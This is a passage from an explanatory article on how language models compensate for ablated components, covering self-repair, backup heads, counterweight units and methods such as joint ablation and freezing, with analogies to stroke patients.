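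The treatment reduced confabulations by 73% without repairing any lesion. A researcher who first examined these patients after treatment would probably conclude that the damaged areas mattered much less than they had seemed to a month earlier.

### Compensation within one forward pass

A language model can compensate for an ablated component without learning anything. In a forward pass, which is one run from the input to the scores for the next token, each layer reads a residual stream that contains what earlier layers added. If researchers ablate an early component, later ones receive different input and produce different output, even though no weights change.

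Locality therefore fails for components after the ablation. It holds for earlier components, which have already produced their output, but only until the model generates a different word, which then becomes input to every layer. Subtractivity is a safer assumption in networks than in patients because an ablation creates no new components or connections. However, the value that researchers insert in place of the original output can still add a false signal, as in spoofing.

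In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied compensation in a model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of one layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts, then measured every layer's direct effect on the model's top answer. A layer's direct effect is what it adds to the answer's logit, not counting its influence through later layers.

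Ablating attention layer 18 on one prompt made attention layer 20 contribute more than usual. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, also lowered it less. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where together they restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model's developers had not used dropout, a training method that disables parts of a network at random, so the model had not learned to compensate through training with parts missing.

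The MLP layers may seem to repair the damage only because they stop counteracting the removed component. Suppose an early component raises a logit by 1 and a later one responds by lowering it by 0.7, for a net gain of 0.3. Removing the early component also removes the input that triggers the later one's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3, although the early component had added 1.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads in several families of models, on ordinary text rather than factual prompts. They defined

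self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct next token's logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly between tokens, and on some tokens the model did better without the head.

Part of the effect came from normalisation, a step that rescales the residual stream before the model computes its logits. Removing a head tends to shorten the residual stream vector, so the model scales up everything that remains. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, the head contributes 0.5, and the rescaling increases by a factor of 1.02. The change is then

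(1.02 − 1) × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31

More than a third of the expected loss disappears, although no other head or MLP layer has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimated that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they regard this figure as only a rough guide. They also found small groups of neurons, which differed between prompts, that behaved like the second component in the earlier example. Because self-repair varied so much between tokens and heads, they doubted that it had a single mechanism.

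### Backups and counterweights

Some components contribute little until others fail. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied this in GPT-2 small, using sentences in which the model must name the person who receives a gift. Earlier researchers had identified three main heads that supply the name and eight backup heads. Removing the main heads reduced the model's preference for the correct name only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, while the direct contribution of the backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing both groups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects, so the interaction was positive, as in the model with a threshold of 1.

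To find backups without knowing them in advance, Gong and colleagues measured the effect of ablating each remaining head with the main heads present and again with them removed. They ranked heads by how much this effect grew. The ranking identified the eight known backups with an AUROC of 0.941, whereas the best method that examined only the intact model reached 0.665. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the score fell to about 0.40, so the backups were specific to the heads they replaced. In a broader test of other mechanisms, the method's scores agreed with measured repair in 11 of 12 cases, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

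Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing switches on after an ablation. They asked four models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers varied the strength of this signal, *λ*, from its normal value of 1 through a neutral 0 to −1, its value for the opposite verdict. They then measured how much each of 81 later units supported the correct verdict:

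support = *own* + *γλ*

Here *own* is what the unit contributes when the signal is neutral, and *γ* is how strongly it responds to the signal. Take a unit with *own* = 1 and *γ* = −3. Normally its support is 1 − 3 = −2, so it opposes the correct verdict. With the signal at zero, its support is 1. A researcher who only deleted the signal would see the unit's support rise by 3 and might think that a backup had become active, when the unit had been responding to the signal all along. Ahmad and colleagues call units with a negative *γ* counterweights. They found 52 of them, along with 16 units that reinforced the signal.

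The two studies partly conflict, since Gong and colleagues describe backups as dormant. But the eight known backups already contributed 0.57 before the ablation, and they contributed more as Gong's group removed more of the main heads. This looks more like a graded response than a switch. Ahmad and colleagues also found that seven of the ten heads they could test in the same circuit followed their formula, all as counterweights. Their claim to a single explanation for self-repair is still premature, because they selected the 81 units for weights that favoured or suppressed words related to truth and falsity, and the main experiment covered only one kind of question with a one-word answer.

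Offsetting also occurs without ablation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what successive layers add to the residual stream in seven families of open models. In five, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous one had added, with an average cosine of about −0.2. The pattern developed during pretraining. GPT-2 did not show it, so it cannot explain the backup heads in that model.

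Models do not always compensate for damage. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers removed the circuit they had identified for the concept of animacy from four models, then searched the rest of each model by the same method. They found no compact backup, though the search could have missed a backup spread over many components. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) examines models that make predictions from tables of data. When researchers disrupted a layer, performance often dropped and then recovered in later layers, but in one model, damage to early layers typically had lasting effects.

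### How to expose a hidden effect

Researchers can test patients repeatedly. If a deficit fades without practice, diaschisis may have caused it, and if it improves with training, relearning is more likely. The two can overlap, so brain scans at each stage would help, especially scans taken during the task. If a second stroke brings back a deficit from which the patient had recovered, the newly damaged area was probably supporting the recovery. But researchers cannot arrange a second stroke or undo either injury.

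In a network, researchers can deliberately remove both components, but choosing which ones is difficult. GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads form 10,296 pairs, and larger models have far more. Gong and colleagues' method avoids testing every pair, but researchers must already know the main components to use it. Larger ablations also do more general damage, so researchers need to compare them with equally damaging ablations elsewhere in the network.

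Restoring one carrier of a signal can bring the behaviour back even when removing that carrier alone changes nothing, as in the model with a threshold of 1. This may be why Che and Li got a higher score for Llama's known–unknown direction from downstream rescue than from removal, although the two scores have different baselines.

A third method is to freeze later components, which means holding their outputs at the values they had before the ablation. When Gong and colleagues removed the main heads and froze the eight backups, the preference for the correct name fell by a further 0.57 logits. This shows that the change in the backups had been preserving some of that preference. Freezing can also rule out normalisation as the cause. When Gong and colleagues held the normalisation factors fixed, their method identified the backups even better, with an AUROC of 0.983.

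Freezing detects redundant components only if they change in response to an ablation, but joint ablation can also detect those that were already doing the same job. In the model with a threshold of 1, component B outputs 1 whether or not A is present. Freezing B at 1 after removing A therefore changes nothing, and their effect appears only when both are removed.

Both methods could help explain the weak effect of removal in Llama. Researchers could remove the known–unknown direction and freeze the later components they suspect of compensating. If abstention fell, compensation had been masking the effect. If it didn't, they could remove other signals of unfamiliarity along with the direction. Freezing every later component would not work, because Che and Li edited the direction at the name, and information from that token can reach the reply only through later attention heads. Freezing all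 of those heads would block the edit's effect and guarantee a null result.
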